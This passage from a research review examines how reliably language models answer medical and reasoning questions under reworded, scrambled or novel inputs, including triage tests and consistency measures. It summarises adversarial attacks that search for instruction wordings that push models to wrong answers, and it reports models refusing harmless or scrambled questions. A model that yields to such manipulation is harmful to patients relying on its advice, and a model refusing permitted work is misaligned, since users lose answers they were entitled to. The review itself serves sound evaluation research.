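The 94% is a worst case. It measures how often an attacker who can see the model's answers and has several attempts eventually finds a change that works. The earlier calculation shows that repeated attempts alone can produce a substantial failure rate, but chance is unlikely to explain most of a rate as high as 94%. The figure matters wherever someone has a motive to push a system towards a particular answer. It doesn't estimate how often the model would be wrong about ordinary patients, who don't search for the wording most likely to mislead it. The drop from 86% to 80% is a better guide to what a single unplanned change in the instructions might do.

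The attacks also worked on open-ended questions. The researchers used 192 cases from HealthBench, a benchmark with grading criteria written by doctors, and attacked the six models that had done best on them. On average, 76% of the attacker's attempts got a model to violate a criterion it had previously met.

### Typos, scrambled text and new questions

Most changes a system meets in daily use are more ordinary than these. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos, stray characters or an irrelevant persona. Of the edited questions they checked, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The table shows how much accuracy fell under the most damaging variant of each kind of edit, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

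| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing, split or merged words | 6.5% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Extra characters before or after the question | 1.9% | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6% | 4.8% | 14.8% |
| Paraphrases | 0.4% | 5.7% | 0.0% |

The larger models handle extra characters far better, but typos reduce the accuracy of all three. The test asked for only the letter of an answer, and GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning, so both commercial models might do better if they could reason more before answering.

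Romanou and colleagues also separate two reasons why a model's results vary. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

variance of Y = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Between-question variance is large when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong, while within-question variance is large when rewording the same question changes whether the model gets it right. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. One gets the same 80 questions in 100 right under every wording, so all its variance is between questions. The other gets every question right under 80% of the wordings, so all its variance is within questions. A user can learn which questions to trust the first model with, but not the second. For some real models, within-question variance made up as much as half of the total. Because each model answered each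 wording only once, this share includes ordinary chance as well as sensitivity to wording.

Small effects of this kind can change which model scores higher in a comparison. A single type of edit changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested stranger changes by rewriting problems from the AIME mathematics competition in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, weaving two problems together or laying out the text in a zigzag. The mathematics stayed the same, and the models received instructions for undoing every change except the simplest. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%.

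Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% for a different reason. It refused to answer most of the problems with scrambled characters. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal is a nuisance, but users can see it, whereas they may not notice a confident wrong answer. The average drop alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

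The layout of the text still affected the stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Part of this drop reflects the difficulty of unscrambling the text, which the original competition does not test. The researchers also counted responses that reached the length limit as wrong, which may have penalised models that needed a long time to decode the problem.

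Golikov and colleagues removed the need for decoding by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem after solving others, while the commercial models held up better. An organization that sends a model a batch of cases at once may get worse answers than a test of single cases would suggest.

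The most direct check on whether a model has memorised old questions is to give it wholly new ones, which none of these tests does. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six leading models of late 2025 each write 50 difficult medical questions. A search found no matches with public question sets. The models scored between 86% and 92% on the full set of 300. On a sample of 90, doctors scored 86%. The models together scored 94%, with a question counted as right if at least three of the six answered it correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

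High scores on new questions are good evidence against simple memorisation. However, the models that took the exam had also written and screened it, and they kept a question only if at least four of the six accepted it as valid. This probably removed some questions on which the models would have disagreed with the answer key. The new questions also had no original versions to compare them with, so the study can't measure how much any model's accuracy fell on unfamiliar questions.

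### Right once and right every time

When a model is right 97% of the time, someone who uses it hundreds of times a day still needs to know whether its errors fall on the same questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times.

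The researchers calculate the chance that four tries, picked at random from the six, are all right. If c of the six were right, the chance is

(c choose 4) / (6 choose 4)

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the four-try chances for the four questions in a group gives the strictest score, the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

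| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at each of four related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single try and by more than 29 points on the strictest score. About four of those points come from Claude refusing to answer harmless questions.

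The first two columns are almost the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), but it did so 92.4% of the time. It nearly always gets a given question right or nearly always gets it wrong, so asking it again would seldom reveal a mistake. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions a model always missed and half from questions it sometimes missed.

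A model that failed one question in a group was only slightly more likely to fail the others. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a group, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. This suggests that the model had the necessary skill and that something about that version of the question caused the failure. Different models often failed the same versions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

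An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception errors, and more reasoning did little to correct them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high took its strictest score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail the researchers had changed. Bedi and colleagues looked for this same fault, and it hasn't disappeared. The judge also found 132 mistakes in simple text procedures, most of them by small models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different answer.

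The benchmark makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their screening models had failed. Individual volunteers got 91% of the questions they tried right, even after the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four volunteers could answer.

### Training a model to see where its reasoning breaks

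Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows exactly what their models trained on, so it is hard to tell whether an altered question is really unfamiliar. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters. The two main operations were replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and moving the first letter to the end. The models learned to write out the intermediate string before the answer.

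The models were right 100% of the time on combinations of operations they had seen in training. After training on three of the four possible pairs, they produced a fully correct solution on the fourth 0.01% of the time.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the two operations in one order and tested it on the opposite order. It got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. Starting from APPLE, replacing the letters gives NCCYR, and moving the first letter to the end then gives CCYRN. In the other order, the steps are PPLEA and then CCYRN. Because the final string is the same, a model that ignores the instructions and follows the order it learned will still score 100% on final answers. If the order of the operations mattered, the same habit would produce wrong answers. In another test, the model wrote the correct steps followed by the wrong answer.

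Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning largely reproduces patterns from the training data. They support this with a theorem that, like the limit on accuracy described earlier, uses the total variation distance between the old and new cases. The theorem only gives an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show that a model will fail. Once the distance reaches one half, the limit no longer rules out any error rate.

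These findings may not apply to the leading models, which are very different. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and were trained on only a handful of operations. A model trained on just three combinations has little basis for learning that operations can be combined freely, whereas a large commercial model has been trained on a great many examples of steps in new arrangements. The researchers also report the same pattern in existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but these are still small by current standards. In their main setup, adding a tiny share of examples of the new kind (0.015%) was enough for a model to adapt quickly, which makes the failure look more like a gap in the training data than a fixed limit on reasoning.

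Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They consider a model that has learned single steps but has never seen the complete task. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German might have to translate English into German. They prove that the error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the steps, and that the constant doesn't grow with the number of steps. Intuitively, a chain can go wrong only if one of its steps does, so a chain of ten steps that each fail 1% of the time fails at most 10% of the time.

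In their experiments, models trained to write out their steps could handle longer chains and new combinations, on both artificial tasks and primary-school maths problems, while models trained without the steps could not. Keeping an explicit record of progress was crucial.

The two studies partly conflict, because Zhao's models also failed on some combinations of familiar operations. The difference probably comes from the training. Zhao's models learned from whole chains and could memorise the order of the steps, while Liang and colleagues start from separate steps that the model can reuse. Their guarantee weakens if the steps are unfamiliar, since each mismatch adds to the possible error. A new arrangement of known steps should therefore worry a user less than a step the model has never learned. Neither study shows which of these situations applies when a commercial model is given an unusual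 patient's case.

### Questions on which experts disagree

The tests described so far assume that each question has one right answer. Medical educators have long had a format for cases with no single right answer, called the script concordance test. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to build one. The examinee reads a short case, considers a possible diagnosis or treatment, and then learns a new fact. They rate how much the fact counts for or against that option on a scale from −2 to +2. In one example, an elderly patient may have a blood clot in the lungs. A CT scan could confirm or rule out the clot, but the dye it requires could harm the patient's weak kidneys.

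The answer key comes from a panel of experienced doctors who take the test separately. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If 15 members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0, an examinee gets 1 point for −2, 0.13 for −1, 0.07 for 0 and nothing for a positive answer.

Script concordance scoring differs most from an ordinary answer key when the panel is divided. If ten of 18 doctors choose one answer and eight choose another, a key that accepts only the majority answer would mark those eight wrong, and the panel would average 56%. Under script concordance scoring, the minority answer earns 0.8 of a point, and the panel would average 91%. If an AI system scored 56% against the ordinary key, that score alone wouldn't establish whether it was as good as the experts or much worse.

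Scores on these tests rise with experience. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports scores for 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6, trainee specialists 71.2 and specialists 76.7. The researchers cut the test from 90 questions to 70 after seeing the responses, which may have widened the gaps between the groups somewhat.

A tester could score a language model in the same way, but the score would measure agreement with a panel, so a model would lose marks for rejecting a mistake that most doctors make. Consistency would also be harder to judge. On the question that divided the panel ten to eight, it would be unfair to call a model unreliable because its answers split in the same proportion, or consistently wrong because it always gave the minority answer. Still, a patient who gets different advice on different days has reason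 to complain, so a model would do better to say that the case is uncertain.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judges urgency. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added examination findings or test results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. In each of the 960 resulting responses, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

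The system under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. This result drew the most attention, but the 64 responses came from only two scenarios.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta (additional test) | 128 | 0 |

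Together, these give 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often the system misjudges emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers included. The system misjudged nearly all 32 variations on one asthma attack, which is serious because asthma attacks are common, but that result is little evidence of how it handles other emergencies.

ChatGPT Health's explanations show where its judgement failed. In the asthma case, it noticed that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised and correctly called this an early sign of poor breathing, but then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It recognized the classic emergencies but missed one in which the danger was that the patient's condition was likely to get worse.

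Half the scenarios were borderline, and for these the researchers accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. By this standard, 96% of the responses were acceptable and only 0.6% were too low. But 61% of them chose the less urgent of the two levels. If the researchers had accepted only the lower level, the same responses would have scored about 61%, and if they had accepted only the higher one, less than 40%. Accepting both levels avoids this dependence on the answer key, but it hides the system's tendency to recommend less urgent care. When both a visit within two days and the emergency department were acceptable, the system recommended the visit 73% of the time.

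The study also showed how altering a case changed the answers. When friends or family played down the symptoms, the recommendation shifted in 13% of borderline responses, compared with 3% otherwise, though nearly all the shifted answers were still acceptable. A more alarming change occurred in the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

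Critics questioned the test's format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) ran the same 60 cases through six leading models in four formats, keeping the medical information constant. It argues that forcing a model to pick a letter reduces graded advice to a single symbol. It also cites Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who found that in open models, internal signals for medical concepts were active while the model read the case but not when it chose the letter. But in the format comparison, rewriting the cases in a patient's own words slightly worsened performance, while combining that rewrite with a forced choice did better than the rewrite alone or the original format. The format clearly affects the measured failure rate, but the evidence doesn't show that free conversation would have eliminated the failures.

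A test with free-text answers found fewer missed emergencies. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of which described emergencies (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). ChatGPT-5.5 rated 8% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The doctors who graded the answers accepted a range of responses wherever more than one was reasonable. When the researchers repeated all the questions about ten days later, the chatbots' answers were clinically consistent with the first ones for 94%, 89% and 85% of the questions.

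The lower rates are a better guide to how often current chatbots miss respiratory emergencies, because they come from 50 separate emergency questions instead of two scenarios. Even an 8% miss rate is high when patients can't breathe. The lower rates don't prove that the ChatGPT Health study's result came from its format, since the models and cases were different too.

### Asking, abstaining or guessing

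When a case lacks a fact that matters, the best response is often to ask for it. Ordinary scoring discourages this. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and asking for more information earns nothing. A model that has a probability p of being right should answer only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers (c is zero), so guessing always improves a model's expected score. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many, the threshold is 90%. For the child with a 70% chance of appendicitis in the earlier example, a model should give a diagnosis under the 50% threshold and ask for another test under the 90% threshold, though its reasoning about the child could be identical in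 both cases.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 medical questions that invite a familiar but wrong response. In 53 of them, one of the options is to seek more information. In one question, a patient on a blood thinner has become lethargic, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain. But the question also states that the patient has no brain. The right response is to find out more about the lethargy, but GPT-4o still raised the possibility of a brain bleed.

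Five doctors averaged 66% on the full set. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. The models date from 2024 and the start of 2025, so these scores are little evidence of how current ones would do. It is also hard to write a fair answer key for such questions, as most of the doctors gave an answer marked wrong on 20 of the 100. The researchers checked the questions for flaws and found no systematic problem.

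Their test of confidence has held up better than their scores. They asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated agreement between the answers as a sign of confidence. Even the best models were overconfident, because they often repeated the same wrong answer. GPT-6.2 Astra shows the same pattern on the few easy questions it misses, so users can't rely on repeating a question to find out when a model should have asked.

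Current models still rarely avoid giving a definite answer when they are wrong, doing so in only 4% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' data. Claude models expressed some doubt on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Such doubt helps only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones, and the researchers did not examine right answers.

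The study by Xiao and colleagues came closest to the way patients use chatbots, but it can't fill this gap. They removed questions that were too incomplete to support a clinical judgement and those for which their experts couldn't agree on a stable answer. That made the grading fairer, but real patients send both kinds of question, and that is when a chatbot most needs to ask questions before giving advice.

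## Do faults in the reasoning predict later errors?

A fault in a system's reasoning might be a warning of four different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. The table applies each to the hypothetical system that gives every child 300 mg of a drug.

| What the fault might predict | In the dosing example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer in the same trace | The trace states the 300 mg rule, so its answer for this child is probably wrong | Strong, though many faults do no harm |
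| Failure on a variant of a case the system got right | The system got a 20 kg child right and will get the same child wrong at 12 kg | Plausible, but apparently never tested directly |
| A model's accuracy in new conditions | Of two models with equal scores, the one that uses such rules more often will lose more accuracy at another hospital | A few indirect results |
| A later incident | A hospital that finds such rules in its logs will go on to give more children a wrong dose | Not examined in the studies below |

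Researchers have mostly studied the top row, because studying it requires only a set of solutions and an answer key. The other three rows are usually more useful to a buyer.

### Wrong answers in the same trace

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, used a panel of four language models to look for defects in reasoning traces. Each model listed the defects it found and rated their severity, and the system combined the lists into one verdict. They ran the panel on 1,920 solutions to the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, all written by another model, Nemotron 3 Super.

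| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | 1,536 | 384 |
| Defects per solution | 0.99 | 4.86 |
| Fatal defects per solution | 0.17 | 2.31 |
| Solutions with at least one defect that matters | 505 (33%) | 372 (97%) |

A solution with a defect was wrong 42% of the time (372 of 877), compared with 20% for all solutions. A solution without one was wrong about 1% of the time (12 of 1,043). On these problems, finding no defect was therefore good evidence that the answer was right. A defect was a reason to check the answer again, but most solutions with defects were still right.

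If a trace shows all its working, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem has to come from a mistake somewhere, so a good checker should find one in nearly every wrong solution. That makes the 97% unsurprising. The 33% is more informative. Some of those 505 solutions probably contain real but harmless faults, like most of the flawed right answers that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics. Others may have been flagged wrongly, since nobody checked the panel's descriptions of the defects against human judgement. The averages also pool all 30 problems, and a hard problem tends to produce both more defects and more wrong answers, so part of the gap may reflect which problem the model was working on.

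An older benchmark, R2PE, covers a wider range of subjects. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2025) built it from about 38,300 answers by six models of the GPT-3.5 era to questions in mathematics, physics, common knowledge and fact-checking. Each model answered each question five times, and the most common answer counted as final. The simplest warning sign is disagreement among the five answers. Comparing the reasoning as well raised the F1 score, which combines how many errors a method catches with how many of its warnings are correct, by an average of 5.1%. This gain is modest, so much of the warning was already available from the answers alone. In one case where the reasoning added information, a model answered four times out of five that an actor was American. That agreement suggested the answer was reliable, but the five traces contained conflicting information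 about the actor, and the answer was wrong.

### Where errors begin and how they spread

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied where failed solutions first go wrong. They had a stronger model, with human checks, review competition mathematics solutions by a model with 1.5 billion parameters and mark the passages that introduced an error and kept the solution from the right answer. More than 85% of these errors began in the first 30% of the reasoning. After the error, the model usually continued to reason coherently from a false premise. When the researchers restarted failed solutions from just before the error, at least one new attempt reached the right answer in more than 20% of cases, so the model had been able to solve those problems.

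The 85% partly reflects how the researchers measured position, as a share of the trace's total length, because failed traces grow longer after the mistake. An error at step 20 of a 40-step solution comes halfway through, but if the model continues to step 100, the same error falls in the first fifth. The study also counts only errors that prevented a right answer, so it shows where those errors start but not how often early errors have that effect.

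Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, didn't judge the steps at all. At each word they calculated

instability = D + H

where D is how much the model's probabilities for the next word have shifted since the previous word, and H is how evenly they are spread over the candidates. On primary-school mathematics, the highest instability in a trace predicted a wrong answer with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A late peak was more often followed by failure than an early peak of the same size, because the model had less room to recover. This is compatible with Zhu's result. A model can notice an early wobble and correct it, or make an early mistake and never notice. The models in both studies were small.

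Some errors can be predicted before the answer appears. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) gave models logic problems that ask whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a list of conditions. They recorded what kind of step each sentence was, such as planning, checking or backtracking, but not whether it was correct. A score based on these step types flagged about 80% of wrong traces by Llama3-8B before the final answer, typically 23 sentences ahead, and 78% of those by OLMo2-13B. For the much larger Llama3-70B, it flagged only 36%, typically with no lead.

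The same study has some evidence that a faulty procedure causes wrong answers rather than just accompanying them. When no assignment works, the solver has to prove that none does, for example by splitting the problem into cases and finding a contradiction in each. On these problems, Llama3-70B often kept proposing assignments and then claimed that one worked. A prompt that told it to search for contradictions raised its accuracy on them from 13% to 85%. However, the prompt may also have made the model more likely to answer "impossible" to any problem, and the researchers graded only its final answers.

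### Careful-looking behaviour is often a poor guide

A reviewer might hope to judge a trace by its style, and trust a model that considers alternatives and admits doubt. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested this on 15,282 traces by 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each behaviour they calculated

lift = P(right answer | behaviour present) − P(right answer | behaviour absent)

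Hard questions can bring out particular behaviours, so the researchers also had one small model answer each of 250 mathematics questions eight times and compared its attempts at the same question. The table gives both results for text-only models, in percentage points. The second column is for the version of the small model trained to reason at length.

| Behaviour | Lift across all questions | Difference between attempts at the same question |
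|---|---|---|
| Certainty matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Corrects an earlier step | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Considers alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expresses doubt | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Across all questions, answers are wrong more often when the reasoning expresses doubt. This relation disappears among attempts at the same question, so in this model doubt seems to be a sign of a hard question rather than a bad attempt. Training for long reasoning makes doubt three to seven times as common and increases self-correction and the weighing of alternatives, but it barely changes how often certainty matches the strength of the reasoning.

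The top row of the table probably overstates what a reviewer could achieve, because GPT-4o had been shown the correct answers when it labelled the traces. A judge that knows an answer is wrong has good reason to call a confident trace overconfident. This problem affects the labels for doubt and alternatives less, because they describe what is explicit in the trace.

Nyandwi and colleagues also measured how often a model was right despite at least one detected fault in its reasoning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, models trained to reason at length were right in 41% of these faulty traces, compared with 18% for ordinary models. On a logic benchmark, the long-reasoning models were right in 11%, compared with 25% for ordinary models. These figures include lucky guesses as well as corrected mistakes. Even so, a fault is a much stronger warning in some models and tasks than in others,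 so a reviewer can't assume that a rule of thumb for one model will work for another.

Sound reasoning can also come before a wrong answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines how models respond when someone challenges their answers. Qwen3-32B's reasoning trace still reached the correct conclusion in about half of the cases where the model first switched away from a right answer. The share was 32% on primary-school arithmetic, where the answer is the last line of the working. A checker that looked only for faulty steps would miss these errors. It would also need to compare the trace's conclusion with the answer.

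### Failure on a variant of the same case

No published study appears to sort right answers by whether their reasoning was sound and then test the same model on variants of those cases. The table below uses invented numbers to show what the results of such a study would look like.

| Reasoning behind the right answer | Variant right | Variant wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (160 answers) | 152 | 8 | 5% |
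| Faulty (40 answers) | 28 | 12 | 30% |

In this example, the model fails the variant six times as often when its original reasoning was faulty. Difficulty alone could produce the same table, so this doesn't show that the faults caused the failures. Suppose that 30 of the 40 faulty answers and 20 of the 160 sound ones were to hard questions, and that the model fails 40% of the variants of hard questions however it reasoned, but never fails the others. That gives 12 failures in the faulty group and 8 in the sound group. To tell whether the faults mattered, the researchers would have to compare faulty and sound answers to questions of similar difficulty.

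They would also need to know whether the fault recurs. An image classifier applies the same learned rule to every picture, but a language model writes a new trace each time. A model that has learned to give every child 300 mg will probably do so again, while one that dropped a minus sign may not drop it next time. Collecting several traces per question would help distinguish recurring faults from one-off slips.

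A fault in the reasoning should predict errors only on variants of a problem that change whatever made the faulty reasoning work. A fair test therefore needs some variants that change this and some that don't.

The cost of expert grading may be one reason for the gap. In the physics study, only 2 of 154 right answers rested on an argument that failed. At that rate, experts would have to grade the traces behind about 3,000 right answers to find 40 such cases. Weaker models would produce them more often, but the results might not apply to stronger models.

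The closest existing work predicts which right answers will hold up when the problem is rewritten, but doesn't look for faults in the reasoning. In the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, entrants try to distinguish robust from spurious reasoning on olympiad mathematics. An answer counts as robust if no kind of rewriting lowers the model's accuracy by more than 10 points, and as spurious if any kind lowers it by 25 points or more. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that uses the model's internal state as it reads a problem, before it writes anything, to estimate how long the problem would take to solve. The method predicts that answers to the easier problems will be robust.

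In the olympiad set, problem difficulty correctly predicted whether a model's answer would survive a rewrite of the problem in 28 of 34 labelled cases. The length of the problem text was right in 24, and a fixed guess for each model in 18. In a second collection of 137 cases, the relation reversed and easier problems were more fragile (AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.35). Ishraq and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to the rewrites. In the olympiad set, most of the answers that failed did so because the rewrite added a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the labels mostly recorded whether a model checks the premises it is given. A different kind of rewrite decided most labels in the second collection. Signs of uncertainty in the reasoning traces predicted robustness hardly better than chance, but most of these tests had too few labelled cases to rule out a moderate effect.

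*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) looks at milder changes, such as replacing the names in a problem or writing "$5" as "5 dollars". Its index, computed from the model's internal activity, predicted which answers would fail, with an AUROC of at most 0.68.

Romanou and colleagues come closer to measuring reasoning quality itself. They had a language model grade reasoning traces from 0 to 100 and found that traces with higher grades were more likely to end in right answers. Editing a question without changing its meaning lowered the grades by about 2 points on average. These grades were for reasoning about the edited question, so they show that quality and accuracy tend to fall together, but not whether a poor grade on the original question predicts a wrong answer to the edited one.

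### A model's fault rate and its accuracy under shift

A fault rate helps a buyer choose the model that will hold up better elsewhere only if it adds information to the accuracy score. On many of the shifts that Miller and colleagues studied, accuracy on the old test already explained more than 98% of the variation between models in accuracy on the new one, so a fault rate could add almost nothing. It could help most on shifts like the tumour slides, where models with equal scores on the old test performed very differently on the new one.

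The clearest example of faults in reasoning predicting later errors comes from the logic puzzles of Bao and colleagues. The models that seldom gave the reason for their right answers were the ones that failed when the convention changed. But the study tested only six models, and the change of convention was well suited to exposing the fault.

Other evidence shows mainly that accuracy alone can mislead. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on undisturbed scientific tasks (96.4% versus 94.8%) but lower when the tasks contained an invalid premise (65.4% versus 73.5%). Knowing how often each model accepts premises without checking them might have predicted this reversal, but the comparison doesn't test that. Such failures may also show few outward signs. When the researchers tampered with data and statistical evidence, the accuracy of all eight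 models fell by 34 to 53 points, while their progress through the tasks fell by less than 4 points.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compares a chess model whose reasoning steps were checked during training with one trained by more usual methods. Both models predicted less accurately when the prompts changed, but the first seems to have lost less accuracy. Sounder reasoning may not be the cause, because training changes many things at once.

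A convincing test would measure how often the reasoning of dozens of similarly accurate models is faulty on familiar cases, then see which models lose the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

### Signals inside the model

If written traces can be unfaithful, a model's internal computation might be a better guide to later errors. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this, mainly on Llama-3-8B, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. To answer systematically, it has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps.

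1. The researchers find the part of the network that holds such an intermediate result, using familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
2. They give the model a new question and copy the contents of that part into the network while it is working on the familiar questions.
3. If the answers to the familiar questions change as the copied result implies, the model has probably computed the result on the new question in its usual way, and the method predicts a right answer.

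When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. Its confidence predicted its errors much less well, with the AUROC falling from 0.79 to 0.63. The AUROC for counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.91 to 0.86, and it was the best method on eight of the ten shifts tested.

This is good evidence that the way a model computes an answer carries information that its confidence lacks. It doesn't show that a fault found in one case predicts an error in a later one, because the method examines the new case itself. The method also requires researchers to know what the model should be computing. On familiar questions from a broad exam whose subjects have little in common except the multiple-choice format, it did no better than confidence.

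In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) adapted the idea to software. Two models wrote programs and then judged whether their own programs were correct. The researchers trained predictors in one programming language to tell when those judgments were right, then tested them in that language and in another.

| Signal (AUROC) | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
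|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the verdict | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Whole internal state | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Only the part that controls the verdict | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, restricting the predictor to the part of the network that controls the verdict preserved most of the signal. A predictor that uses the whole network can pick up features that accompany errors in one language but not in another, so it too may rely on shortcuts. The restriction did not help for gpt-oss. Predictors transferred even less well to a different benchmark. Those trained on programming puzzles scored between 0.45 and 0.49 on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts on practical tasks, slightly worse than guessing.

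Campos and colleagues then compared programs written for the same problem. Under a change of language, the trained signals for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts fell to about 0.62. Much of their apparent success had come from identifying problems where the model's verdicts are unreliable. This can help a team decide which problems need proper testing, but it is much less useful for choosing between two candidate programs.

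### Confidence, agreement and estimates without labels

Faults in reasoning also have to be compared with warnings that are easier to obtain. *ODP-Bench* compares ten ways of estimating accuracy on new cases without knowing the right answers, using 1,444 trained classifiers and 29 datasets of images and text. It scores how well each method ranks the classifiers by accuracy, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a completely reversed one. The three methods below are among its four best overall.

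| New cases | Share of confident answers | Agreement between models | Predicted mix of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with digital corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Tumour slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays of a subgroup that models handle badly | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

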